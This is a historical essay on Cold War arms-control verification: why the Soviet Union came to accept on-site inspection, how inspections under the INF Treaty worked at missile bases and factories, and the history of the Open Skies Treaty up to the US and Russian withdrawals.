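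It is not entirely clear how far Moscow had gone. Savranskaya and Blanton say that in late March it proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which was more than the Americans would accept. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says the April draft left out suspect sites and that Soviet negotiators could not explain important parts of their own position. Both accounts may be right, because Soviet public statements still promised more than the negotiators in Geneva had worked out. The agency was also writing for senators who were about to vote on the treaty, so it had a reason to make the American side look consistently tougher. By June the Soviet negotiators were also demanding access to suspect sites, on their own terms.

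According to Time, some American hardliners had seen challenge inspections as a way to make the Soviets reject a treaty. Now the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies objected to the American proposal because they feared that Moscow would accept it. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group, said that nobody had thought seriously about what Soviet inspections of American facilities would mean. A Pentagon official said the idea of Soviet inspectors "tramping through" a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". That summer Shevardnadze proposed extremely strict inspections of chemical weapons installations, missile sites and factories, and in late August the United States eased its demands in Geneva.

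The White House said it no longer needed challenge inspections because a worldwide ban would leave no missile factories or operating launch sites to inspect. This was a reasonable argument about declared sites, but challenge inspections were meant to find undeclared missiles, which could still exist under a ban. (A hidden force would at least be less useful, since its owner could not test it in flight.) Some conservatives noticed this gap, including James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation, who complained that the new arrangements did not guarantee that the Soviets wouldn't cheat.

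The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history discusses the drawbacks more openly. Because any right of inspection would be reciprocal, the government had weighed the benefits against Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" in the United States. It decided that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better. The United States faced the same transparency–security trade-off that it had told Moscow for decades not to worry about. The ban probably made the retreat easier, but the agencies' objections would have been just as strong without it.

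American officials remembered the lesson. In February 1988, Shultz told colleagues that they would have to balance the intrusiveness of the inspections they required against the effect on "our own security" (quoted in Vaynman, *Enemies in Agreement*, 2026).

### Demand and supply

Western governments had asked for some form of inspection for most of the time since 1955, although they dropped the request for SALT I, did not always mean it, and asked for less when the Soviet Union was likely to agree. Soviet willingness to accept inspection changed in 1986. A good explanation therefore has to cover what happened in Moscow and why it did not happen ten years earlier.

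Both countries' attitudes to inspection changed over time. Kokeyev and Androsov point out that the Soviet Union first officially proposed on-site inspection in March 1928, for cases where there was good reason to suspect a violation. At that time the United States would not tolerate foreign inspectors.

The limits of satellites explain why the Americans wanted inspectors for the INF Treaty, but not why the Soviet Union began to accept inspection. Satellites had been just as bad at counting SS-20s in 1977, when the Soviet Union began deploying them, and nobody in Moscow offered inspection then. The Stockholm agreement did not concern missiles.

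Economic strain is a better candidate, since Gorbachev wanted to move resources from weapons to the rest of the economy. Before Reykjavik he told colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are at the limit of our capabilities". Yet after the summit he assured the Politburo that defence spending would not be touched, and the essay in Boston Review dates serious budget pressure to the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty. The treaty saved little money quickly, because the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles and now had to pay to destroy them. Economic trouble made Gorbachev want to end the arms race, which made a deal that needed inspection more valuable to him, but it did not make inspectors less dangerous.

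Nuclear parity made inspection less dangerous, because by the 1970s the Soviet Union had so many missiles that it no longer feared a disarming first strike as it had in 1955. But parity doesn't explain the timing, because the Soviet Union refused most inspection for another fourteen years after SALT I. Kokeyev and Androsov attribute part of the delay to habit. They write that Western insistence on inspectors during the 1950s and 1960s was at times "nothing short of obsession", and that it created a distrust that remained after its cause was gone.

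The secret Ogarkov was guarding had also lost some of its value. Savranskaya and Blanton describe General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 on how fast an army could advance across a nuclear battlefield. The plans called for 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that even 50 was impossible and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. The advances stayed in the plans because Communist Party doctrine required plans to end in victory.

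Moscow had a more recent reason to want the INF Treaty. From late 1983 the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) quotes Gorbachev's later description of them as "a pistol held to our head". Savranskaya and Blanton think removing these missiles was why much of the Soviet military supported the treaty despite its unequal numbers. The wish to remove them was a strong motive for the treaty, but again it cannot explain Stockholm, and the Soviet Union first responded to the Pershings by walking out of the talks.

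Scientists helped, though probably not by directly changing minds about inspection. The physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev advised Gorbachev and doubted that SDI would work. As Gorbachev's fear of SDI faded, he could stop making every other agreement depend on it. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from exile, argued publicly in February 1987 for rapid progress on arms control, even if that meant a separate INF treaty. Some historians credit his speech with the decision, but the internal papers that Savranskaya and Blanton cite suggest that Yakovlev's memorandum mattered more. The seismic stations gave the Soviet government some experience of foreigners taking measurements near a secret site, but it could end the experiment whenever it liked and had not granted a right of inspection. The Americans also needed official permission to come,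 so their presence was partly a result of the new openness.

Historians disagree about how much Chernobyl influenced the Soviet decision. The essay in Boston Review treats the accident as a turning point that discredited secrecy and led fairly directly to the Stockholm agreement. Hotta, who studied the Stockholm talks, says it was not decisive. The record from Geneva supports Hotta, at least on the accident's immediate effect, because Soviet negotiators were still stalling on verification in May and June, as they had in February. The accident may still have made it harder for officials to defend secrecy inside the government.

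A related explanation, reported by Coe and Vaynman, is that Soviet leaders came to see military secrecy as a cover for incompetence. Rust's flight must have strengthened that impression, but it came eight months after Stockholm and three months after the separate INF offer, so it can only have confirmed a view that Gorbachev already held. Military secrecy also hid how good the missiles were, and parts of the government maintained it even after the leadership had accepted inspectors. On 16 October 1987, officials preparing the final INF data discussed the Oka again. Their papers gave a modified version a real range of up to 600 kilometres, and the drafters advised against telling the Americans.

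The change of leadership fits the dates best. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze came to office in 1985, and the concessions followed in 1986 and 1987. Parity, the economy and the Pershings gave any Soviet leader reasons to reconsider, but Gorbachev's predecessors had faced most of the same facts and kept refusing. Gorbachev had been in power for more than a year, and had spoken in favour of inspection, before his negotiators acted on it. He first had to replace Gromyko and override the General Staff, which he could do because a general secretary had great power over appointments. Even Akhromeyev, who had designed the plan to abolish nuclear weapons, resisted on-site inspection until the political leadership insisted. Soviet acceptance therefore required a leader who wanted inspection and had control over the officials who would have to admit the inspectors.

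### Vaynman's argument from uncertainty

Vaynman gives domestic politics a different role. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that political upheaval in one country makes its rivals less certain of its intentions, which can make arms control possible. For example, a government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat will not sign anything. If a new leader in the rival country brings that figure down towards 50 per cent, the government still does not trust the rival, but a deal with intensive monitoring is now worth the risk. Vaynman calls this path "risking". In the other path, "hedging", states that used to rely on informal understandings become less sure of each other and make a written agreement with light monitoring.

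The INF Treaty is her leading example of risking. On 10 September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to decide how much verification to demand, and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had their own doubts. A memorandum of December 1986 noted that Reagan was in a "serious position" at home after the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the midterm elections. Vaynman's 2014 dissertation of the same title also tested the argument on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007, and found that changes of leadership and public unrest made an agreement more likely.

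Vaynman's evidence is stronger for the American side than for the Soviet side. American officials became less sure that the Soviet Union would cheat, and they insisted on a heavily monitored treaty. Vaynman admits that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, and she has to infer that the leaders "must have wondered" whether Reagan had become serious.

The timing doesn't show whether her explanation or the simpler one is right, because Gorbachev's arrival changed Soviet policy and American beliefs together. But the Americans had already asked for what the Soviet Union now conceded, and they had done so when they were confident that it would cheat. Uncertainty about Gorbachev probably explains Washington's readiness to sign a treaty with him better than his willingness to admit inspectors.

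## How did inspection under the INF Treaty work?

The INF Treaty came into force on 1 June 1988, and inspectors from each country arrived in the other a month later. Both governments had agreed to let foreign inspectors into their missile bases, but neither wanted them to learn more than necessary. Much of the treaty therefore specifies where inspectors could go and what they could measure there.

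### What the treaty banned

The *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987) required both countries to destroy the missiles, their launchers and much of the related equipment. Neither country could make or flight-test ground-launched missiles of these ranges again. The treaty defined the missiles by range, so the ban also covered those carrying ordinary explosives.

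Under a total ban, a single SS-20 was proof of a violation. The ban also removed the lawful activity that could have hidden cheating. If the Soviet Union had kept 33 SS-20s, as the Reykjavik formula allowed, it would also have kept crews, spare parts and test flights for them, all of which a secret force could have used.

The ban did not fully apply until June 1991. The two countries had 18 months to destroy missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years for the rest. In the meantime, the treaty set limits that fell over time, and checking them required counting the launchers that remained. By the end of the 29th month, for example, each side could keep only enough deployed launchers to carry 171 warheads, which for the Soviet Union meant 57 SS-20 launchers.

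### The list of missiles and sites

When they signed the treaty, the two governments exchanged lists of all their missiles, launchers and support equipment as of 1 November 1987, with numbers, locations and technical details. They updated the lists when the treaty came into force and every six months afterwards.

A missile also had to be somewhere that its owner had declared. An SS-20 could be in a listed deployment area, at a listed support site such as a repair depot, or in transit between them. A journey could take no more than 25 days. The owner had to report it within 48 hours of its end, giving the missile's position for at least every four days along the way. Analysts who spotted an SS-20 launcher in a satellite photograph could then check whether the treaty allowed it to be there, instead of having to work out whether they had already counted it.

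Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites on the list, including some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 American ones in the United States and Western Europe. The Soviet Union had a thousand more missiles than the United States and kept them at many small bases, so it had to open about four times as many sites to inspection.

### Visits to the bases

The US Defense Department set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988. The agency sent American inspectors abroad and escorted Soviet inspectors around American sites. One of its three deputy directors came from the FBI to handle counterintelligence. Its Soviet counterpart was the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Moscow.

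The protocol on inspections, which the Federation of American Scientists has on its website, set different rules for each kind of visit:

| Inspection | When the host learned which site | Largest team | Time at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 to 48 hours after the team landed | 10 | 24 hours |
| Close-out | 4 to 24 hours after the team landed | 10 | 24 hours |
| Short-notice | 4 to 24 hours after the team landed | 10 | 24 hours |
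| Elimination | At least 72 hours before the team landed | 20 | Until the work was finished |
| Portal monitoring | Known in advance | 30 | Permanent |

For a short-notice visit, the inspecting side gave 16 hours' warning that a team was coming, and the team leader named the site only after landing at an agreed airport. The host then had nine hours to get the team there, which usually meant flying. After an hour of briefings and up to 24 hours of inspection, the two sides had four hours to write and sign a report.

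Inspectors could go anywhere within the boundary marked on the site diagram, but they could look inside only buildings, vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned item. They could only measure the outside of anything smaller, to confirm that it was too small. They could examine and measure the exterior of a declared missile but not take it apart. They could also patrol the perimeter and check large vehicles leaving the site.

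Inspectors could not take photographs themselves. If something puzzled them and the escorts could not explain it, an escort photographed it with the inspectors' Polaroid camera, and each side kept a print. The host country also examined the team's equipment on arrival and could impound anything unrelated to the inspection.

The inspections depended on knowing the true size of each missile. Early in the process, Commander John Williams of the US Navy led a team that picked one missile of each Soviet type at random, along with its launcher, and measured and weighed them. Later American teams used those figures as their standard. A Soviet team likewise measured and weighed American missiles.

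The *baseline inspections* of July and August 1988 checked the exchanged lists against what was at the sites. The Americans made 114 visits covering 129 Soviet sites, and the Soviets made 31. Tamara McKenna, an interpreter on one of the first American teams, told Harahan she was surprised by how hard the hosts tried to show everything. But the listed missile factories were closed to baseline teams.

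*Elimination inspections* were different because neither country could destroy a missile unless the other's inspectors were present. The owner gave 30 days' notice, and before work began the inspectors checked the missiles against the numbers and types it had reported. Crews then blew up, burned, crushed or cut apart the missiles, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The Soviet Union also destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them, which the treaty allowed during the first six months.

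Once a base had no banned missiles left, its owner could declare it closed, and the other side had 60 days to make a *close-out inspection*. In July 1988 an American team inspected Hranice, in Czechoslovakia, where the Soviet army had kept SS-12 missiles. The Czechoslovak army had already taken over the barracks, so the inspectors also made random checks on Czechoslovak army vehicles. Travel could be much harder than the inspections themselves. One American team covered 37,000 kilometres in five weeks to watch crews destroy missiles at two sites and then check one closed base near the Pacific.

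*Short-notice inspections* continued for 13 years. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors could choose any site on the list, open or closed, except the former missile factories. If each side had used all 185 visits and spread them evenly, the Americans would have visited each Soviet site about 1.4 times, and the Soviets would have visited each American site about six times. The Soviet Union was therefore probably deterred less by the number of visits than by not knowing which site the Americans would choose next.

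The most difficult sites to check were SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted. An SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister that could have concealed an SS-20. But nuclear warheads give off neutrons, and the SS-25 had one warhead while the SS-20 had three. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured the neutrons coming from both kinds of missile. Later inspectors placed a detector outside a canister and compared its reading with those measurements. If the reading differed by more than 50 per cent from what an SS-25 should produce, the host had to open the canister. Even if every reading was normal, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and look inside. The detector could distinguish one warhead from three while revealing little about the warheads' design.

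### A canister leaves Votkinsk

American inspectors lived in Votkinsk, a closed city of about 100,000 people in the Urals, where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the permitted SS-25. The treaty allowed a permitted missile to have one stage that looked like part of a banned missile, as long as none of its other stages did. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, so the inspectors checked the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

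The inspectors could not enter the plant, but they patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watched a road and a railway line that ran out past their compound. Before a shipment reached the gate, the plant had to tell them whether the shipment was large and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage, and whether it contained a missile.

The inspectors then measured the railcar. If it was too small to hold an SS-20, it could leave, whatever was in it. The treaty also allowed them to weigh vehicles and let any that were too light leave, but the Americans decided not to install scales at Votkinsk. If a railcar was big enough but the plant had declared no missile, the inspectors could look for containers or covered objects of the right size. If they found one, the plant had to show that it wasn't an SS-20.

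Inspectors could not identify a declared missile by measuring its canister, because the canisters for the permitted SS-25 and the banned SS-20 were much the same size. A cable therefore pulled the railcar through a scanner called CargoScan, which had an X-ray source on one side of the track and a detector on the other. From the image, inspectors could measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage without opening the canister. If the stage was 3.07 metres long, the missile was an SS-25 and could leave.

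Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened to look at the missile inside. The missile had to stay in the canister, and the inspectors could measure only the length and diameter of its stages.

The Americans learned the outside dimensions of the SS-25, which the Soviet Union had to reveal for the check to work. They did not watch the missile being built or see its parts laid out, and they did not need to know how its guidance system or warhead worked. They learned even less from most vehicles, which were too small to need opening.

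The scanner mattered because eight openings a year were a weak safeguard by themselves. Suppose the plant shipped 60 canisters in a year and three of them held SS-20s. Opening eight at random would give inspectors about a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one, whereas they could check all 60 with the scanner.

### The dispute over the scanner

The Americans began monitoring Votkinsk in July 1988, but the scanner was not ready until January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, replied that the treaty and a supplementary agreement signed in December already covered these points.

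On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. Peterson's team measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. The railcar stayed in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, until 9 March, when plant officials announced that they were taking it away. Peterson declared that they were denying the United States its rights. He had photographs taken and asked to see inside the missile's canister, and the Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left the same day after inspectors had checked them by hand but not scanned them.

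Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and experts from Washington and Moscow spent five days at the plant. They agreed on changes to the procedures, which Harahan says did not reduce what the scanner could do under the treaty. The scanner was working by the end of March.

The objection to tape storage was probably more than an excuse for delay, because the Americans could have taken a recorded image away and studied it for details other than the length of a stage. But the Soviet Union had accepted X-ray imaging in principle in the treaty, and it acted before the two sides had settled the dispute. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency covered the episode in its February 1991 report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance.

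### The Soviet post in Utah

The United States let the Soviets monitor an American factory so that the terms would be reciprocal. It did not have the problem that made monitoring necessary at Votkinsk, because it made no permitted missile with a stage resembling a banned one. The American factory, Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, near Salt Lake City, had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987 and was still producing other motors. Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out each week.

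Soviet inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988 and agreed to start work after the Independence Day holiday. They checked whether vehicles leaving the plant could hold a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. Vehicles large enough to hold one had to leave by a special road past the Soviet post, where inspectors measured the cargo with a tape and a fixed rod. The Soviet Union had the right to install an X-ray scanner but did not do so.

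Both governments restricted the resident inspectors outside working hours. At Votkinsk, the Americans lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a day ahead to go out, always with an escort. An American nurse there recalled that the hosts refused about as often as they agreed. In Utah, Soviet inspectors spoke to clubs and went to sports events, but they could not visit private homes. These rules limited what the residents could learn about the surrounding area, but they did not prevent all personal relationships. At least half a dozen marriages resulted from the Votkinsk post, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

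### The results

The United States destroyed its last Pershing II on 6 May 1991, and the Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20 a few days later. By then the two countries had destroyed a total of 2,692 missiles.

Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2001). But the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) had already counted 554 Soviet and Russian inspections by June 1994, which is hard to reconcile with the later total. The discrepancy may come from how officials counted work at the two factory gates. Without the gates, the 1994 figures show about 450 American inspections and 270 by the other side. Each side had made 105 short-notice visits by then, its full quota.

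Officials at first expected the American inspection agency to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. At that rate, 13 years of inspections would have cost the agency about $1.6 billion. By comparison, Shearer had estimated that making the MX missile visible to Soviet satellites would cost several billion dollars. Outside the agency's budget, hosts paid for many of the visitors' meals, beds and flights, and American military aircraft carried inspectors and equipment around the world.

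Many questions inspectors raised had ordinary explanations. At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors noticed that some cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the treaty photographs, and that some training missiles did not match each other. Their American escort explained the discrepancies, and the inspectors recorded the discrepancies without alleging a violation. If an explanation had not satisfied them, their government could have taken the matter to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva.

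### What inspectors could not see

General Lajoie said in September 1988 that INF inspection was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". Inspectors could visit only places on the exchanged lists, so they could not search an unlisted warehouse or forest for hidden SS-20s. Inspectors at Votkinsk could not tell how many missiles had left the plant before July 1988. A baseline team could confirm that a base held the declared number of missiles, but not that the Soviet Union had declared every base.

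The United States relied on satellites and other intelligence sources to detect missiles at undeclared sites. It also relied on the difficulty of keeping a hidden force useful, since the missiles would have needed maintenance and trained crews, and a test flight would have been a violation that American sensors might well detect. Secret missiles would have gained the Soviet Union fairly little while it still had a large long-range arsenal. Shearer had made the same point about a few hundred hidden warheads.

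This was a reasonable bet, but the lists could still be incomplete. The Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-23 in October 1989. In September 1991 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sent Congress a special report on SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe. Any missiles still there were undeclared, so inspectors could not have accounted for them by visiting the declared bases.

Inspections under the treaty ended on 31 May 2001, although its ban had no expiry date. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START, but neither side could demand an INF inspection. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations, there had been no INF inspections for 17 years (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

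## What did the 1992 Open Skies Treaty add to satellites?

Two dozen states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It let members photograph any point on one another's territory from the air, whereas the INF Treaty had opened only listed sites to inspection. It is not obvious why anyone wanted the new treaty, since American satellites had already been photographing Russia for more than 30 years. The treaty limited no weapons, and it restricted the aircraft's cameras to a level of detail that a good satellite could match.

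### Bush's offer and the Soviet objections

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea on 12 May 1989, in the first foreign policy speech of his presidency. Boulden attributes the timing to politics, since Gorbachev seemed to be making all the bold proposals in arms control and Bush needed some of his own. Bush was also asking the Soviet Union to make its new openness permanent, and letting foreign aircraft in would be a visible way to do so.

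He also argued on technical grounds that satellites did not watch the Soviet Union all the time and that aircraft would help fill the gaps. This was true, but the flights could fill only a little of the gap. The treaty eventually allowed 42 a year over Russia and Belarus together, fewer than one a week.

Unlike Eisenhower, Bush wanted to include both sides' allies. Joe Clark, Canada's foreign minister, made the best case for this. He wrote that only large countries had satellites, but every party to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe would need to assure its public, on its own judgement, that the others were complying.

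*Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, dismissed the speech as "offers from the past", but in September 1989 Shevardnadze accepted the idea in principle. NATO then proposed that each country use its own aircraft, within a quota, and that no area be off limits. In January 1990 Canada made a test flight over Hungary, according to the Hungarian Government's *The anniversary of the signing and entering into force of the treaty*.

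The two alliances began negotiating in Ottawa that February. The Warsaw Pact wanted fewer flights, fewer kinds of sensor, a common fleet of aircraft, and a single shared centre to process the images. The Soviet delegation also insisted that only Soviet aircraft fly over Soviet territory. It refused to compromise on the main points, although its allies were willing to. At a second round in Budapest, it wanted the treaty to cover military bases abroad, as Bulganin had in 1955. The talks ended on 11 May 1990 without a treaty.

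Exactly a year later, Hungary and Romania signed their own agreement. Their ambassadors to the United Nations circulated the text in *Letter dated 21 May 1991* (Erdős and Munteanu, 1991). Each country could make four flights a year over the other on 24 hours' notice, each lasting up to three hours and covering up to 1,200 kilometres. The host could inspect the aircraft and put two monitors on board. It could ask the crew to avoid airspace only if it was dangerous, and the detour had to stay as close as safety allowed.

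The two governments said they hoped to gain "valuable experience" for the wider treaty. Krasznai (1992), in *A bilateral accord that helped resume the Open Skies Conference*, credits the agreement with helping to restart the talks. The agreement showed that two members of the Warsaw Pact could accept most of what NATO had proposed. It is hard to judge how much it influenced Moscow, because the Soviet Union was falling apart at the time and Russia, not the Soviet Union, signed the treaty in 1992.

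The final treaty met several Soviet demands. Members could use only sensors that all of them could buy, any member could obtain the images, and a host country could insist on supplying the aircraft. NATO got its main demand, that no area be off limits.

### A flight from start to finish

Under the rules in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), each member had to accept a quota of flights each year. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus combined, 12 each for Germany and Ukraine, and two for Portugal. A member could make no more flights than it accepted, and could use at most half of them on any one country, so the United States could fly over Russia and Belarus up to 21 times a year.

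To photograph a Russian air base, the United States had to notify Russia and all the other members at least 72 hours before its crew arrived. The notice gave the approximate length of the flight but not the route.

The aircraft landed with covers over its cameras that nobody could remove from inside, so the crew could not take pictures on the way in. Russian inspectors checked the covers and then the aircraft itself. According to the annexes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, they checked whether the sensors matched the ones that members had already examined and certified, and looked for anything else on board, such as equipment for recording radio or radar signals, which was illegal. The inspectors had to finish at least four hours before the flight.

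The American crew gave Russia its planned route after landing there, at least 24 hours before the observation flight. From Kubinka, near Moscow, the flight could cover up to 5,000 kilometres. It could pass over areas closed to ordinary aircraft, but it could not circle over one spot or go within ten kilometres of the border of a country outside the treaty. Russia had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, for instance because of bad weather, but the changes could not prevent the crew from observing any place. If the two sides still disagreed after eight hours, the Americans could call off the flight without it counting against their quota. The crew had to complete any flight within 96 hours of arriving.

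Two Russian monitors and an interpreter flew with the crew, plus one more monitor for each sensor control station. If Russia supplied the aircraft instead, the Americans had the same right to put their people on board.

The treaty allowed four kinds of sensor and limited the *resolution* of each, meaning the smallest distance between two objects at which they still appear separate:

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Use |
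|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 30 centimetres | Detailed pictures in daylight |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | Live pictures on board |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimetres | Heat, such as that of a running engine |
| Radar | 3 metres | Pictures at night and through cloud |

A camera captures more detail when the aircraft flies lower, so each camera had a minimum flying height. Richter (2020), in *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty*, says the permitted resolution was enough to tell a battle tank from an armoured infantry vehicle, and one type of missile from another. He adds that members had not introduced the infrared scanners or the radar by 2020.

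The film stayed on board until the flight ended, and the crew could not transmit pictures from the air. Both sides watched as each roll went into a sealed container, and Russia could have a copy. Within a week of leaving, the Americans had to send a report to every member, and any member could then order copies of the images.

### What the flights were good for

The treaty gave the United States few pictures that it could not have taken from orbit. Richter points out that an aircraft can fly below the clouds and go where its operator wants at a few days' notice, while a satellite follows a fixed orbit and has little fuel for changing it. But the host country knew the route a day ahead. According to an introduction to the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Pentagon set up a system to warn American sites that a flight might photograph them, so they could cover sensitive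 equipment or move it indoors. Russian bases could presumably do the same.

Other members gained more. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* observes that the flights let countries without satellites collect information themselves. These countries could borrow an aircraft or join another member's flight, and nine states shared a set of cameras. By 2020 members had made more than 1,500 flights, about 500 of them over Russia and Belarus. Americans took part in about 200 of those 500, and other countries made the rest without them. Between March and July 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Western states flew 22 times over western Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine also used the treaty to watch Russian troops gathering near its border, according to CSIS's *Storm Clouds Gather Over Open Skies Treaty*. Without the treaty, Ukraine would have depended on what friendly countries with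 satellites chose to share.

Like an inspector's signed report, the images were also easier to use in an argument than secret intelligence. When a government shows a picture from its own satellite, others may suspect that it chose or altered the picture. But Russian officers were on board when Open Skies crews photographed Russia, and Moscow could get a copy of the film, so it could hardly call the photographs fake. Richter thinks this was one of the treaty's most important advantages. However, only treaty members received the images, and they could use them only for the treaty's purposes. Governments could also accept a photograph as genuine and still disagree about what it meant, as they did with the radar near Krasnoyarsk.

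Accepting a flight was also a signal, which was Bush's main point in 1989. A government preparing a surprise attack would not want foreign officers choosing a route over its bases. But satellites made this signal weaker as well as less risky to send. In 1955 Moscow had feared that flights would show the Americans where to aim. By 1992 the Americans had long known, so Russia gave away little by letting them fly. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the transparency–security trade-off had become mild. The signal was probably clearest when a state refused a flight, because the others then knew where it didn't want them to look.

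### Was it a gift to Russian intelligence?

American critics of the treaty, mostly Republican senators and later officials of the Trump administration, said satellites already gave the United States better pictures and Russia was using its flights to spy. One senior official complained in 2019 that a Russian aircraft had flown over Washington two years earlier and observed critical military and political sites. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia had "weaponized" the treaty.

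Richter replies that this was the language of the Cold War. Americans helped certify the Russian cameras, inspected the aircraft, and flew on it as escorts. The United States also flew over Russia about three times as often as Russia flew over it. In 2019 there were 18 American flights and seven Russian ones.

This only partly answers the charge. The escorts could make sure that the Russians followed the rules, but even a compliant flight collects collateral information. The 1996 introduction warned that a skilled analyst might learn trade secrets from the layout of a plant, its ventilation or its cooling ponds. A country with poorer satellites would also gain more from each flight, so counting flights doesn't show who gained more overall.

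By 2020 anyone could buy satellite images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, so Russia could have got much of what it photographed on Open Skies flights without the treaty. Critics of the treaty made the same point about American flights over Russia, and they were more or less right that the United States did not need the pictures. Their argument was much weaker for America's allies, who could not replace the flights so easily and whose confidence was a large part of what the treaty was for.

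### Georgia and Kaliningrad

The treaty entered into force only on 1 January 2002, after Russia ratified it. Most flights went smoothly, but two disputes over Russian territory lasted for years.

The first dispute followed Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. Russia recognised the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. It argued that the ten-kilometre rule applied because they had not joined the treaty, and from 2010 it barred flights along its border with them. Almost every other member considered the regions part of Georgia, which had joined. The ban had little effect on what members could see, because the treaty let cameras cover the ground up to 50 kilometres on either side of an aircraft. The Russian foreign ministry said so itself, according to the Arms Control Association. But accepting the ban would have meant accepting that the regions were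 states. Georgia stopped admitting Russian flights in 2012. Davis writes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the dispute prevented members from agreeing on quotas for 2018, so no regular flights took place that year.

The second concerned Kaliningrad, a small and heavily armed piece of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish crew spent hours flying over it, using the distance allowed for the whole of western Russia, and local air traffic had to stop. Russia then limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres. The Moscow Times (2020) reports that American officials complained that Russia was preventing their flights there. This was an exaggeration, because the territory covers only about 15,000 square kilometres and a crew could still see most of it on a 500-kilometre flight. Russia was still in the wrong, because no member could change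 the rules by itself.

The United States retaliated in 2017 by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska, and Russia reduced the number of airfields that American crews could use. In September 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian crew fly over a large military exercise. It cited safety and offered another time, which the Americans turned down. This was arguably worse than either of the older disputes, because the flights were supposed to observe such exercises.

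### The two withdrawals

Until 2017 the State Department's public reports expressed concern about Russian conduct without finding Russia in violation. The 2018 report, the first drafted entirely by the Trump administration, found a violation. On 22 May 2020 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave. Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. But that February Russia had let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, so the worst restriction there was already easing. Richter concludes that the decision had more to do with the administration's distrust of international agreements than with Russia's recent conduct.

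Ten NATO members and two partner countries said they shared the concerns about Russia but regretted the American decision to leave the treaty and would stay in it themselves. A group of retired European commanders and ministers warned that Russia would still be able to fly over American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. The United States left on 22 November 2020.

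Russia then complained that America's allies could still photograph its territory and might pass the images to Washington. In January 2021 it began the legal steps to withdraw, and President Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Russia left that December.

The treaty remains in force for the other members. They can still fly over one another and share the images, and their commission in Vienna still handles quotas and technical questions. But about a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus, and allies had never had much reason to inspect each other. In 2017 Germany bought an Airbus A319 for its observation flights and expected to have it ready by mid-2021, about six months before Russia left.

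## Did inspection replace spying, and why has most of it ended?

No arms control treaty required either side to spy less in return for inspections. Moscow did open its bases at the end of the Cold War, and people often describe this as a trade that ended Washington's need to spy on them. But American satellites, which had photographed Russian missile bases since the 1960s, were still doing so when Russia left the Treaty on Open Skies in December 2021. By then, American inspectors had not visited one of those bases for 21 months.

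### Who counted what

The INF Treaty and the later strategic treaties, START and New START, let each side use its national technical means, such as satellites, and forbade the other to interfere with them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two governments collected most of the information they needed by these means and used inspections to confirm the data they exchanged.

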